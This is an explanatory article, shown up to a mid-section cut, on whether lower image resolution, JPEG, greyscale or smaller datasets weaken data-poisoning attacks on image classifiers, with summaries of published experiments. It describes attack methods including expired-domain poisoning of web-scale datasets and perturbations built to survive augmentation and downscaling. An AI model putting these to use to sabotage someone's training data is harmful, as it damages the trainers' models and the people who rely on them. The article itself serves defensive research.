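# Whether lower image resolution or less training data limits data poisoning of vision models

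## What is data poisoning, and where do resolution and dataset size come in?

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. In computer vision, the examples are images with labels or captions, and the usual target is an image classifier, a program that takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Most experiments use convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters across the image to detect edges, textures and larger shapes.

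Many poisons are changes to pixel values too faint for a person to see. A simple defense is to shrink or compress every training image, which may remove these changes along with the fine detail. Another is to train on fewer images, and so include fewer poisoned ones. Whether either works depends on the poisoner's goal, how the poisoner computed the changes, and when the trainer discards information.

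### What poisoners want

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts data poisoning by objective. An availability poison degrades the whole model. For images, this usually means making small changes to most or all of the training set so that the trained model fails on clean pictures. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) altered all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, labelled 94.77% of test images correctly after training on the originals and 19.93% after training on the altered copies. Guessing would score about 10%. The paper's name for such images, "unlearnable examples", is still used, though *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists others, including "delusive attacks".

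Huang and colleagues meant for people to add their noise to photographs before posting them, so that nobody could train a useful model on the photographs without permission. The paper calls the person who adds the noise the defender. In the threat model of data poisoning, the same person is the poisoner, and the party whose model fails is the trainer. A technique that removes the noise therefore protects a trainer from sabotage, but it also helps a company that scraped the photographs without asking.

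A model with a backdoor appears to work normally, and gives the attacker's chosen label only when the image contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker controls. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs that mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%. The attacker has to alter the training images and later add the trigger to the object or picture that the finished model will classify.

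A targeted poison makes a model misclassify one chosen image without adding a trigger to it or altering it in any other way. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) chose a photograph of an otter and made faint changes to photographs of labradors in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered pictures made up 0.1% of the data and kept their correct label, yet a newly trained network classified the otter as a dog. Their example of an attacker is a smuggler who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular suitcase. This example may make the method look more effective than it would be in practice, since a scanner will not see the exact photograph the attacker worked from. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-tested several older poisons under the same conditions. Feature collision,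 a targeted attack from 2018, succeeded in 92% of trials on the intended photograph but in only 7% when they flipped that photograph left to right.

### How researchers measure a poison

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. An availability poison lowers clean accuracy, so a trainer with a trustworthy test set will notice it. Backdoors and targeted poisons barely change clean accuracy, so a trainer who relies on that score can deploy a poisoned model without noticing.

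The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that the poisoner has altered or added. It ranges from 100% in the CIFAR-10 experiment above to a few images in a million.

The perturbation budget caps the change to each image. Computers commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. Researchers generally treat changes of that size as invisible. The budget is supposed to keep a poison clean-label, meaning that the picture still carries the label a person would give it. Some attacks described as clean-label don't meet that standard. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a cat that one such attack, feature collision, had made unrecognisable. When they limited that attack to 8/255, its success rate fell from 92% to 7%. Results at different budgets are therefore hard to compare, and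 a defence that stops poisons with small changes may do little against those with larger ones.

### The poisoner's problem

The poisoner picks the perturbations, but the damage appears only after somebody else has trained a model on them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, write the availability version as one optimisation nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

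$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f^*(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad f^*\in\arg\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $\delta_i$ the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the model $f^*$ that best fits the poisoned images. In the left-hand part, the poisoner chooses perturbations that make this model's average loss on clean images large. For a targeted poison, training stays the same, but the poisoner instead wants a *small* loss on the otter paired with the label "dog".

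Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, because improving a candidate poison would mean tracing the effect of every pixel back through the entire training run. Attackers instead approximate the solution using a surrogate model, a network of their own that stands in for the victim's.

Huang and colleagues drop the outer goal. They train the surrogate for a few steps, adjust the images to lower its loss on them further, and repeat until almost no error remains. A model later trained on these images learns little from the pictures themselves. Geiping and colleagues keep a trained surrogate fixed. They compute the direction in which its weights would move if it trained on the otter with the false label, then alter the dog photographs until training on them together would move the weights in the same direction. This takes about as much computation as one pass of training over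 the dataset. They estimate that MetaPoison, the previous best method, takes the equivalent of 8,893 passes.

Availability attacks work so well because the perturbation is an easy shortcut to the label. The network learns this shortcut and neglects the object in the picture, but clean test images don't contain the shortcut. Yu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict labels from the perturbations of several such attacks, without the photographs. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of them, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

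Poisoning is less effective when the surrogate differs from the victim model it stands in for. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the *Witches' Brew* attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as surrogate and 1% of the images poisoned. It succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim was also a ResNet-18, but in 25% and 8% of trials against two networks of other designs.

### From web page to training run

Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses, so everyone who trains on them must download the images separately. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, works this way. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that anyone can buy an expired domain and serve different images from the old addresses. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the collection.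 In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. The trained model then gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. They looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack on LAION-400M or a smaller collection and found none. The real poisoning incidents that NIST lists involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

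A poisoner normally cannot change an image after it is downloaded for training, and the image may already have lost some detail by then. Websites often re-encode and resize images for unrelated reasons. Carlini and colleagues propose checking each file against a cryptographic fingerprint, but they count it as a drawback that the check would also reject these harmlessly altered copies. A poisoner who posts images through such a site cannot rely on the exact pixel values reaching the dataset.

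Next comes resizing. A network usually expects images of one fixed size, and most photographs are larger, so *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) treats downscaling as a mandatory step. Practically every trainer already lowers resolution, then, and the open question is what that does to a poison and whether going further would help. (The step can also work for the attacker, who may craft a picture that turns into a different one when it shrinks.)

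Most trainers apply augmentation during training, randomly cropping, shifting or mirroring each image on every pass so that the network does not memorise exact pixels. This weakens poisons that aren't designed to withstand it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation and a standard rescaling of pixel values to the training of the victim networks, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 42%. Geiping and colleagues designed their poisons to survive augmentation. While computing the perturbations, they apply random shifts, crops and flips to the poisoned images, then resample them to full size.

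### Two meanings of "less data"

Write $g$ for whatever the trainer does to each picture, whether shrinking, JPEG compression or conversion to grey, and $S$ for the set of images the trainer keeps. Training now minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f(g(x_i+\delta_i)),y_i\big)$$

Lowering the resolution changes $g$ and shrinking the dataset changes $S$, so the two have little in common.

A change to $g$ leaves every poisoned image in the training set but may weaken the perturbation in each one. The change helps if it removes more of the information the poison relies on than of the information the classifier needs to recognise the object. Shrinking, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion discard different information, so success with one is not evidence that another will work.

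Changing $S$ does not weaken the perturbations in the images that remain. If the trainer drops images at random, the poisoning rate stays roughly the same but the number of poisoned images falls. At a rate of 1%, cutting a dataset from 50,000 images to 5,000 reduces the poisoned images from 500 to about 50. Experiments are needed to determine whether a poison depends on the rate or the count. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1%, varied the dataset size, and found no consistent trend across attacks. Random dropping has no obvious benefit against an availability poison that covers the whole dataset, because every remaining image is still poisoned.

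Clean images do help there. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and the rest untouched, Huang and colleagues measured 86.85% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 84.30% when they trained on the 10,000 clean images alone. A trainer who could identify the clean images would therefore lose little accuracy by discarding the rest. However, clean images of other classes don't make up for a class in which every image is poisoned. In the same team's face-recognition test, the photographs of 50 people were poisoned and those of 10,525 others were not. The model recognised the 50 in 16% of clean test photographs and the others in 86%. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same pattern with a newer poison on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to nearly zero on the poisoned classes and hardly fell on the others.

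### The size at which the poisoner works

Experiments also differ in whether the poisoned images are resized before they reach the network. On CIFAR-10, the poisoner usually computes perturbations on 32-by-32 images and the victim trains on images of the same size, so the perturbation arrives as designed. Even when Huang and colleagues used noise from ImageNet to protect CIFAR-10 images, they first shrank the ImageNet images to 32 by 32. Such a poison loses pixels only if the trainer deliberately shrinks the images below the normal input size.

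A person might instead add noise to a holiday photograph before uploading it. The photograph may be thousands of pixels wide, and the trainer will shrink it before the network sees it. If the poisoner didn't account for this step when designing the noise, ordinary downscaling could act as an accidental defence. Results from poisons made at the network's input size provide little evidence about this case.

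### What a working defence would have to show

Lower resolution or less training data limits poisoning only if it reduces the poison's effect. For backdoors and targeted poisons, that means a lower attack success rate. For availability poisons, it means a recovery of clean accuracy. Partial recovery is common and can be misleading, because accuracy can rise a lot and still be poor. Huang and colleagues tried four augmentation techniques against their own noise, and the best raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 19.93% to only 58.51%.

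A defence must also leave the model accurate enough to be useful. Shrinking every photograph to a few pixels would destroy most poisons, but also most of the information about what the photograph shows. Training on fewer images also lowers accuracy. A ResNet-18 that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained from scratch on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images reached 59.71% accuracy, against 94.96% with the full set. A fair test of any such defence therefore uses a model trained on clean images after the same reduction as its baseline, to separate the damage done by the poison from the accuracy lost to the reduction itself.

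Finally, both results should hold against a poisoner who knows about the defence. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and repeats their advice to test new defences the same way. Those 13 defences were against attacks on already trained models, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning. Shrinking and compression are public, predictable operations, so a poisoner who expects them can include $g$ when solving the nested problem.

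## What does downscaling do to a poison hidden in an image?

Downscaling programs normally replace each pixel with an average over its neighbourhood, then keep only some of the averaged pixels. Some programs skip the averaging, so a poison that averaging would have weakened keeps its full strength.

How much a poison fades depends on its spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness or colour varies across the image. Gravel and fur are mostly high frequency, while a clear sky is mostly low. One cycle from light to dark and back needs at least two pixels, so a row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 cycles and a row of 16 pixels at most 8. If a program shrinks the longer row to the shorter one by dropping every second pixel, stripes of 12 cycles no longer fit and reappear as false stripes of 4 cycles. This error is called aliasing, and averaging pixels beforehand to prevent it is called anti-aliasing.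 If the program first averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, the false stripes keep only 38% of their contrast, while genuine stripes of 4 cycles keep 92%. Averaging in pairs is a crude filter because it has no sharp cut-off between coarse and fine patterns.

Averaging is also easy to analyse, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With $g$ again for the reduction, $x$ for the photograph and $\delta$ for the perturbation, and apart from a little rounding,

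$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)+g(\delta)$$

Anyone who knows the perturbation can therefore work out what downscaling does to it without knowing the photograph. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (Frehr, Pontoppidan et al., 2026) splits an image into a low-resolution version and the residual that downscaling discards. A perturbation splits the same way, and downscaling removes only the part in the residual.

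### Halving a poisoned image

A poisoner might move every pixel value in an image up or down by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. If someone then halves the image's width and height by averaging 2-by-2 blocks of pixels, the result depends on how the ups and downs are arranged.

In a fine checkerboard, every block contains two raised and two lowered pixels. They cancel, and the poison is gone.

If the poisoner picks each sign independently at random, six of the 16 possible sign patterns in a block average to 0, eight leave a change of 4 levels and two leave the full 8. The standard deviation of the change falls from 8/255 to 4/255. Averaging blocks of $k$ by $k$ pixels divides the original standard deviation by $k$. Shrinking a photograph from 2,016 pixels wide to 224 gives $k=9$, which reduces the standard deviation of random 8-level changes to less than one level.

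A change that is constant over each block survives at the full 8/255. If tiles are exactly as large as the blocks, their survival depends on how they line up with the averaging grid. When 2-by-2 tiles of alternating sign sit one pixel off the grid, every block contains equal numbers of raised and lowered pixels, and the pattern cancels. Broader patches of constant colour don't depend on this alignment to survive. Availability poisons include both fine and broad patterns.

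If the program keeps only the top-left pixel of each block instead of averaging, every change that remains is still 8 levels. Random signs stay random. The checkerboard becomes a uniform shift of the whole image, because the change to the top-left pixel has the same sign in every block. An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps can also put the poison in those alone.

Downscaling without averaging also harms ordinary accuracy. In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels with six common methods and trained the same small network on each version. Five methods gave very similar results, but nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies single pixels without averaging, did worst at all six learning rates. A trainer therefore has little reason to use it apart from speed.

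### Why a fainter perturbation may still work

Halving a perturbation does not necessarily halve its effect. Suppose an availability poisoner adds one random pattern to every cat photograph and another to every dog photograph. Averaging makes both patterns fainter, but every cat photograph still carries the same one. The network can still use that pattern as a shortcut to the label if it remains easier to learn than a cat's shape. The worked example can't show whether it does, so finding out requires training a model.

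Frehr and colleagues offer some theory on this point, although they had clean images in mind. They measure the influence of a training image by how much it shifts the distribution of models that training could produce. Write $\mathrm{KL}_h$ for the influence of the full-resolution image and $\mathrm{KL}_l$ for that of its low-resolution version. If the loss changes roughly in a straight line with small changes to the image, then approximately

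$$\left(1-\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}_h}{\mathrm{KL}_l}\le\left(1+\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{\|x_r\|^2_{\Sigma_g}}{\sigma_l^2}$$

Here $x_r$ is the discarded residual and $\sigma_l^2$ measures how much the loss on the low-resolution image varies from one possible model to another. The subscript $\Sigma_g$ means that the size of the residual is weighted by how much the models differ in their sensitivity to each part of it. If $\rho$ is near zero, the two versions have about the same influence. Because of the weighting, a residual of tiny pixel changes can matter a lot if it lies in a direction to which the loss is sensitive, and poisoners look for such directions. The number of brightness levels that survive downscaling is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the poison can still do.

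*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a measurement on real images that has a similar limit. The researchers took 512 ImageNet images with adversarial perturbations and repeatedly halved them by average pooling, the block averaging described above. After each step they compared the perturbation's histogram with a Gaussian (bell curve) of the same mean and variance, and the two grew steadily more alike. The central limit theorem predicts this, since averages of many independent numbers tend towards a bell curve. In a separate test with artificial noise on a single picture, they kept one pixel per block instead of averaging, and the noise kept its original distribution.

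The bell curve always had the same variance as the perturbation, so the comparison tested the perturbation's shape and not its strength. Lin and colleagues wanted a Gaussian shape because the reconstruction methods they build on are good at removing Gaussian noise. They first enlarged the images to 2,048 pixels a side, so the first three halvings only brought them back to 256, close to the usual ImageNet size. The perturbations came from test-time attacks, which alter an image shown to a trained model. A training poison might behave the same way under pooling, but the experiment did not include one.

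### Patches and random crops

The limit of 8 levels doesn't apply when a backdoor trigger is a visible patch. A 3-by-3-pixel patch covers about 0.9% of a 32-by-32 image, and halving the image doesn't change that share. Wherever the patch is, it completely fills one averaging block, so one pixel of the smaller image shows the trigger's colour at full strength and its neighbours show it diluted. Halving does more damage to fine detail inside the patch. For instance, a black-and-white checkerboard blurs to grey.

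In ordinary training the amount of shrinking also varies from one pass to the next. The standard augmentation for ImageNet cuts a random rectangle out of the photograph and resizes it to the network's input size. The side of this rectangle ranges from 28% to 100% of the side of the photograph (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*). For a square photograph of 500 pixels and an input of 224, the resizing ranges from shrinking the rectangle by a factor of 2.2 to enlarging it by a factor of 1.6. Under the paper's sampling rule, about one pass in eight enlarges the rectangle, and on those passes no averaging weakens the perturbation. At an input size of 64 pixels, every rectangle would shrink, by factors between 2.2 and 7.8.

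### JPEG, greyscale and fewer colour levels

Most experiments on reducing image detail as a defence use other operations than downscaling.

JPEG keeps the number of pixels but stores small blocks of them less precisely. The encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores colour at half the resolution, so only the colour is downscaled. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to something close to a checkerboard. Finally, it rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns and grow as the quality setting falls, so many fine patterns end up with a weight of zero.

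Unlike averaging, rounding affects a perturbation differently depending on the photograph. Suppose JPEG rounds the weight of some pattern to the nearest multiple of 40, and the perturbation adds 15 to that weight. If the photograph has a weight of 0, the total of 15 rounds to 0 and the perturbation vanishes. If the photograph has a weight of 10, the total of 25 rounds to 40, while the clean photograph would have rounded to 0, so a change of 15 becomes a change of 40. JPEG can therefore amplify a perturbation, even if it usually acts like a simple filter that removes high frequencies.

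*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested JPEG compression against data poisons. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object from a small set of pictures, and the poisons stop it from learning the object. Compression brought the strengths and frequencies of the poison signal closer to those of clean images. Compression alone was not enough to let the generator learn from the poisoned pictures, but it made the other defences in the paper work better. This is a reason for caution about JPEG, but it doesn't predict what would happen with classifiers, which learn differently from image generators.

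Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, typically about 30% red, 59% green and 11% blue. It preserves spatial detail. A perturbation that changes all three colours equally keeps its full strength, while one that raises red by 8 levels and lowers blue by 8 shrinks to about 1.5 levels.

Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer possible levels. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the 256 levels to 16, which lie 17 of the old levels apart. Rounding to these levels removes an increase of 8 from some pixels, but where the increase crosses a rounding boundary, the change grows to 17. If the original values are spread evenly, this happens to 8 in every 17 pixels, so the average change is still 8. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which an attacker could set every pixel of a picture to 49% or 51%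 of full brightness. A person would see plain grey, but reduction to 1 bit would turn the picture into any black-and-white image the attacker chose.

Averaging 2-by-2 blocks of pixels removes a checkerboard perturbation of 8 levels, equal in all three colours, but doesn't change a faint tint over the whole picture with 8 levels more red and 8 less blue. Converting the picture to greyscale instead preserves the checkerboard and nearly removes the tint.

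Xu and colleagues saw a similar mismatch, again with test-time attacks. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 images per attack and then applied either 4-bit colour or a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. One attack, which makes small changes to most pixels, cut accuracy to 0%, and 4-bit colour raised it to 84%. Under a related attack that drastically changes about 2% of the pixels, accuracy with 4-bit colour reached only 7% to 10%. The median filter restored accuracy to between 83% and 88% against both attacks, because a few extreme pixels rarely determine a median. On unaltered images, however, it lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%, while 4-bit colour lowered it to 93.1%. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kurakin and others in which JPEG compression at a quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful attacks with changes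 of 16 levels.

### What low resolution costs in accuracy

Chrabaszcz and colleagues made small versions of ImageNet that keep all 1,000 classes and every image, which makes it easy to measure how much downscaling reduces accuracy. Networks with six to ten million adjustable parameters reached 60.5% accuracy at 64 by 64 pixels, 54.6% at 32 by 32 and 40.1% at 16 by 16. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used deeper networks for larger images. Larger networks recovered part of the lost accuracy. The best one at 32 by 32 reached 59.0%, about the same as AlexNet, a pioneering network from 2012, achieved on images with about 50 times as many pixels.

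Touvron and colleagues used one design, a ResNet-50, throughout. They trained it on ImageNet at several crop sizes and tested each model at several others. These are the percentages of test images it labelled correctly, without any adjustment to the new size:

| Test size (pixels) | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
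| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |

When training and testing images are the same size, reducing them from 224 pixels to 128 discards two thirds of the pixels and lowers accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Reducing them to 64 lowers it by 13.8 points. By the arithmetic of the worked example, shrinking a finished 224-pixel image to 128 leaves roughly half of an independent random perturbation, and shrinking it to 64 leaves about a quarter. A trainer can therefore weaken fine random noise somewhat with a small loss of accuracy, but the loss grows quickly with further shrinking. Images that start at 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, leave much less room for shrinking.

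How much accuracy downscaling loses also depends on the task. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell six species of birds of prey apart. The model labelled 92.1% of images correctly at 224 pixels, 86.1% at 64 and 80.5% at 32. With only six species to separate, accuracy fell less than half as much between 224 and 64 pixels as it did on ImageNet.

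### Training at one size and testing at another

A trainer who shrinks the training images to weaken a poison, but leaves later images at full size, can lose accuracy. In the table, the model trained at 64 pixels labelled 63.2% of images correctly when tested at 64 pixels, but 55.3% at 224 and 23.8% at 384. Somebody who saw only the last figure might blame the poison for errors that the mismatch in resolution caused.

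Touvron and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the size of objects and to the statistics inside the network. A convolutional network doesn't automatically recognise an object at a size that was absent from its training images. Random cropping zooms in during training, so objects in test images are on average about 80% of their training size, and can be as small as a third of it. This is why a model often does best on test images somewhat larger than its training crops. The model trained at 224 pixels reached 78.4% accuracy at 288, and *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern. Most of this advantage disappeared when Touvron and colleagues trained with fixed-size crops.

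The internal statistics change because a ResNet-50 averages its final features over the whole image before classifying it. At 224 pixels it averages over a 7-by-7 grid, and at 64 pixels over a 2-by-2 grid. With so few positions to average, the share of features that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and large values also became more common. The last layer had been trained only on the range of values produced at 224 pixels.

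Convolutional networks regain most of the accuracy they lose on small images when they are retrained at that size. Nishikawa compared retrained models with models that had trained on sharp images and were then tested on shrunken ones enlarged back to 224 pixels. At 16 pixels, a ResNet-50 scored 23.9% without retraining and 71.7% with it, while guessing among the six species would score 16.7%. Much of the lost accuracy was therefore not due to missing information about the bird, though Nishikawa cautions that the two set-ups differ in more than retraining. In the same study, large transformers, another type of network, had already learned from unlabelled images and mostly did slightly worse after retraining at sizes above 16 pixels. *LR0.FM* (2025) tested models that match images to text descriptions, without retraining them. Across 15 datasets, their accuracy began to fall at 64 by 64 pixels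 and fell more steeply below 32 by 32.

Touvron and colleagues have a remedy that takes less compute. They train at low resolution, then briefly retrain only the last layers at the test resolution. A ResNet-50 trained at 128 pixels reached 77.1% accuracy at 224 this way, compared with 77.0% for one trained at 224 throughout. The retraining can weaken the protection against poison, though, because it uses the same training images at the larger size, which brings back some of the fine detail that shrinking removed. Only the last layers can learn from that detail, which may limit the harm from any poison in it, but a cautious trainer would use images from a trusted source for this step.

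## Does compression rescue a model when every training image is poisoned?

Compression usually rescues the model when the images are small. Heavy JPEG compression of the CIFAR-10 training set restores clean accuracy to about 80% under most published availability poisons, although compression this strong lowers accuracy by about nine points even when there is no poison. Recovery is weaker on larger photographs. Nobody appears to have tested downscaling directly, and the most similar methods that have been tested often fail.

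### Why the poison works

With a linear classifier, Yu and colleagues found that the perturbations of several availability poisons are almost linearly separable by class. A program could therefore identify the class by computing a weighted sum of the perturbation's pixel values for each class, with fixed weights, and picking the highest. Once a network uses this shortcut to predict nearly all its training labels correctly, its loss is close to zero, and further training teaches it little about what cats look like.

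Separability could still be a side effect of whatever harms the model. To test this, Yu and colleagues built perturbations designed only to be separable. They drew random numbers in clusters, one per class, enlarged each set into a coarse pattern of patches and added the pattern to a photograph. These perturbations poisoned models about as well as earlier attacks, without a surrogate model or any optimisation. Making them for ImageNet took seconds, compared with dozens of hours for other attacks.

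Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, found that a network trained on poisoned images relied on the added noise as a shortcut, and that compression disrupted that noise. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 images carrying the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues. It labelled only 16.77% of clean test images correctly, but 99.85% of test images with the same kind of noise added. When they compressed those noisy test images first, accuracy fell to 11.89%, close to guessing.

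One poison does more than supply a meaningless shortcut. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) starts from a fully trained network and alters each photograph until that network sees a different class, while the label stays correct. A cat photograph might acquire faint features that networks associate with dogs. A new model trained on such images learns that dog features mean "cat", and then mislabels real dogs. This would explain why clean accuracy under this targeted adversarial poison can fall below the 10% expected from guessing. (The poison targets a class for each perturbation, and is not a targeted poison in the sense of misclassifying one chosen image.)

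Linear separability may not be the whole explanation either. A defence called orthogonal projection fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images and removes the patterns it relies on. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this defence raised accuracy to 89.73% under Yu and colleagues' synthetic poison, but only to 29.45% under one made of repeating textures. This suggests that some shortcuts are harder to remove than others. It doesn't refute the shortcut explanation, because a single linear classifier might miss part of a separable signal.

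The explanation also has limited scope. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, call it the predominant one but note that it was developed for classifiers. They trained a network on several tasks at once and found that existing poisons did little harm to tasks such as segmentation, which divides a picture into regions. A pattern that reveals one label for a whole image is of little use when the model must label every region. The results below all concern classification.

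### Twelve poisons and two kinds of pattern

Liu and colleagues set out to challenge what they call the common belief that there was no practical defence against availability poisons. They collected twelve poisons and sorted them by the surrogate model used to make them.

Five of the twelve poisons come from surrogate models that had barely begun training, and they appear as broad blotches with large differences between the colour channels. Four more come from fully trained surrogates and look like fine texture. The remaining three need no surrogate: Yu and colleagues' coarse patches, an "autoregressive" poison that computes each pixel from its neighbours and so produces fine texture, and a poison that changes a single pixel in each image.

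Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which networks learn. A network tends to fit coarse patterns before fine ones, so a poisoner who optimises against a surrogate model early in its training gets coarse perturbations. To check this, they computed perturbations against one surrogate after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes through the data, and the patterns became finer with more training. They judged this by looking at pictures of the perturbations and did not measure the frequencies.

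This grouping suggested two treatments, which they named Image Shortcut Squeezing (ISS). Greyscale conversion should remove coarse patterns that depend on colour, and JPEG should remove fine texture. To test this, they poisoned all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, compressed them and trained a ResNet-18. They did not compress the test images. JPEG quality was 10 out of 100, low enough to leave visible blocks in a photograph. These are the clean accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured, in percent:

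| Poison | Surrogate | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 | 84.99 |
| Deep Confuse | lightly trained | 16.30 | 93.07 | 81.84 | 78.00 |
| Neural tangent | lightly trained | 42.46 | 74.32 | 69.49 | 70.05 |
| Error-minimising | lightly trained | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 84.80 |
| Robust error-minimising | lightly trained | 25.44 | 92.84 | 82.28 | 82.99 |
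| ShortcutGen | lightly trained | 33.05 | 86.42 | 79.49 | 76.38 |
| TensorClog | fully trained | 88.70 | 79.75 | 85.29 | 84.55 |
| Hypocritical | fully trained | 71.54 | 61.86 | 85.45 | 84.91 |
| Targeted adversarial | fully trained | 8.17 | 9.11 | 83.87 | 83.31 |
| Self-ensemble | fully trained | 3.85 | 3.57 | 84.37 | 84.12 |
| Synthetic separable | none | 19.07 | 82.47 | 83.01 | 84.59 |
| Autoregressive | none | 13.28 | 34.04 | 85.15 | 83.17 |
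| One-pixel | none | 36.55 | 42.44 | 82.53 | 14.41 |

Greyscale conversion works very well against some poisons and not at all against others. It raises accuracy under the error-minimising poison from 21.05% to 93.01%, slightly above the 92.41% that greyscale training reaches on clean images. Under the targeted adversarial poison, it leaves accuracy at 9.11%. TensorClog and the hypocritical poison do relatively little harm at this budget, and greyscale lowers accuracy against them compared with no defence.

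A side experiment with the error-minimising poison shows why losing colour helps. Liu and colleagues copied a single channel into all three instead of averaging them. The perturbation in that channel kept its full strength, yet accuracy rose to 86.60–87.91%. The network must therefore have relied mainly on differences between channels.

JPEG compression works against a wider range of poisons. Under eleven of the twelve, accuracy comes within six points of the 85.38% reached by training on clean images with the same compression, but under the neural tangent poison it is only 69.49%. When Liu and colleagues averaged the error-minimising and targeted adversarial perturbations, accuracy was 84.62% with JPEG and 18.93% with greyscale training. Storing each colour value in 2 bits did worse than JPEG against every poison.

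### What the rescue costs

The 93% figures are for a trainer who knows which poison is present. A trainer who doesn't could apply JPEG compression to every image, but on clean data this lowers accuracy from 94.68% to 85.38%, while greyscale lowers it only to 92.41%. Applying both gives 83.79% on clean data and between 79% and 83% under every poison except neural tangent. A trainer with trustworthy test images would do better to train one model with each treatment and keep the most accurate.

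Compressing the test images as well doesn't recover the lost accuracy. On clean data, applying JPEG to both training and test images gave 79.56% accuracy, about six points lower than applying it to the training images alone. The mismatch between compressed training images and uncompressed test images therefore hurts accuracy less here than compressing the test images would.

Adversarial training was the strongest defence before ISS. At each step, it alters the training images within a small budget to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered copies. This teaches the model to ignore changes of that size, including most poisons. Adversarial training reached 84.99% accuracy on clean data, about the same as JPEG. Over the eleven poisons other than one-pixel, it averaged 81.5% and JPEG averaged 82.0%. The one-pixel poison makes too large a change for adversarial training to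 cover, and accuracy fell to 14.41%. According to Liu and colleagues, training with ISS took one seventh of the time. The clearest advantages of compression are therefore its shorter training time and its effectiveness against a wider range of poisons.

The setting of these tests helped the poisoner in two ways, because the victim trained the same kind of network as the surrogate and every image was poisoned. Poisons that cover only part of the data do much less harm. JPEG worked about as well when the victim trained a different convolutional network. Four others reached 76% to 86% accuracy with JPEG, again leaving out the neural tangent poison. A vision transformer reached only 53% to 63%. Liu and colleagues give no clean-data score for the transformer, but JPEG lowered its accuracy under the two weakest poisons, so compression probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

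### Later tests on CIFAR-10

Researchers now use the 2023 figures as a baseline, and designers of new poisons routinely test against ISS. In 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with twelve earlier poisons, seven of them from the original study, and averaged three training runs for each.

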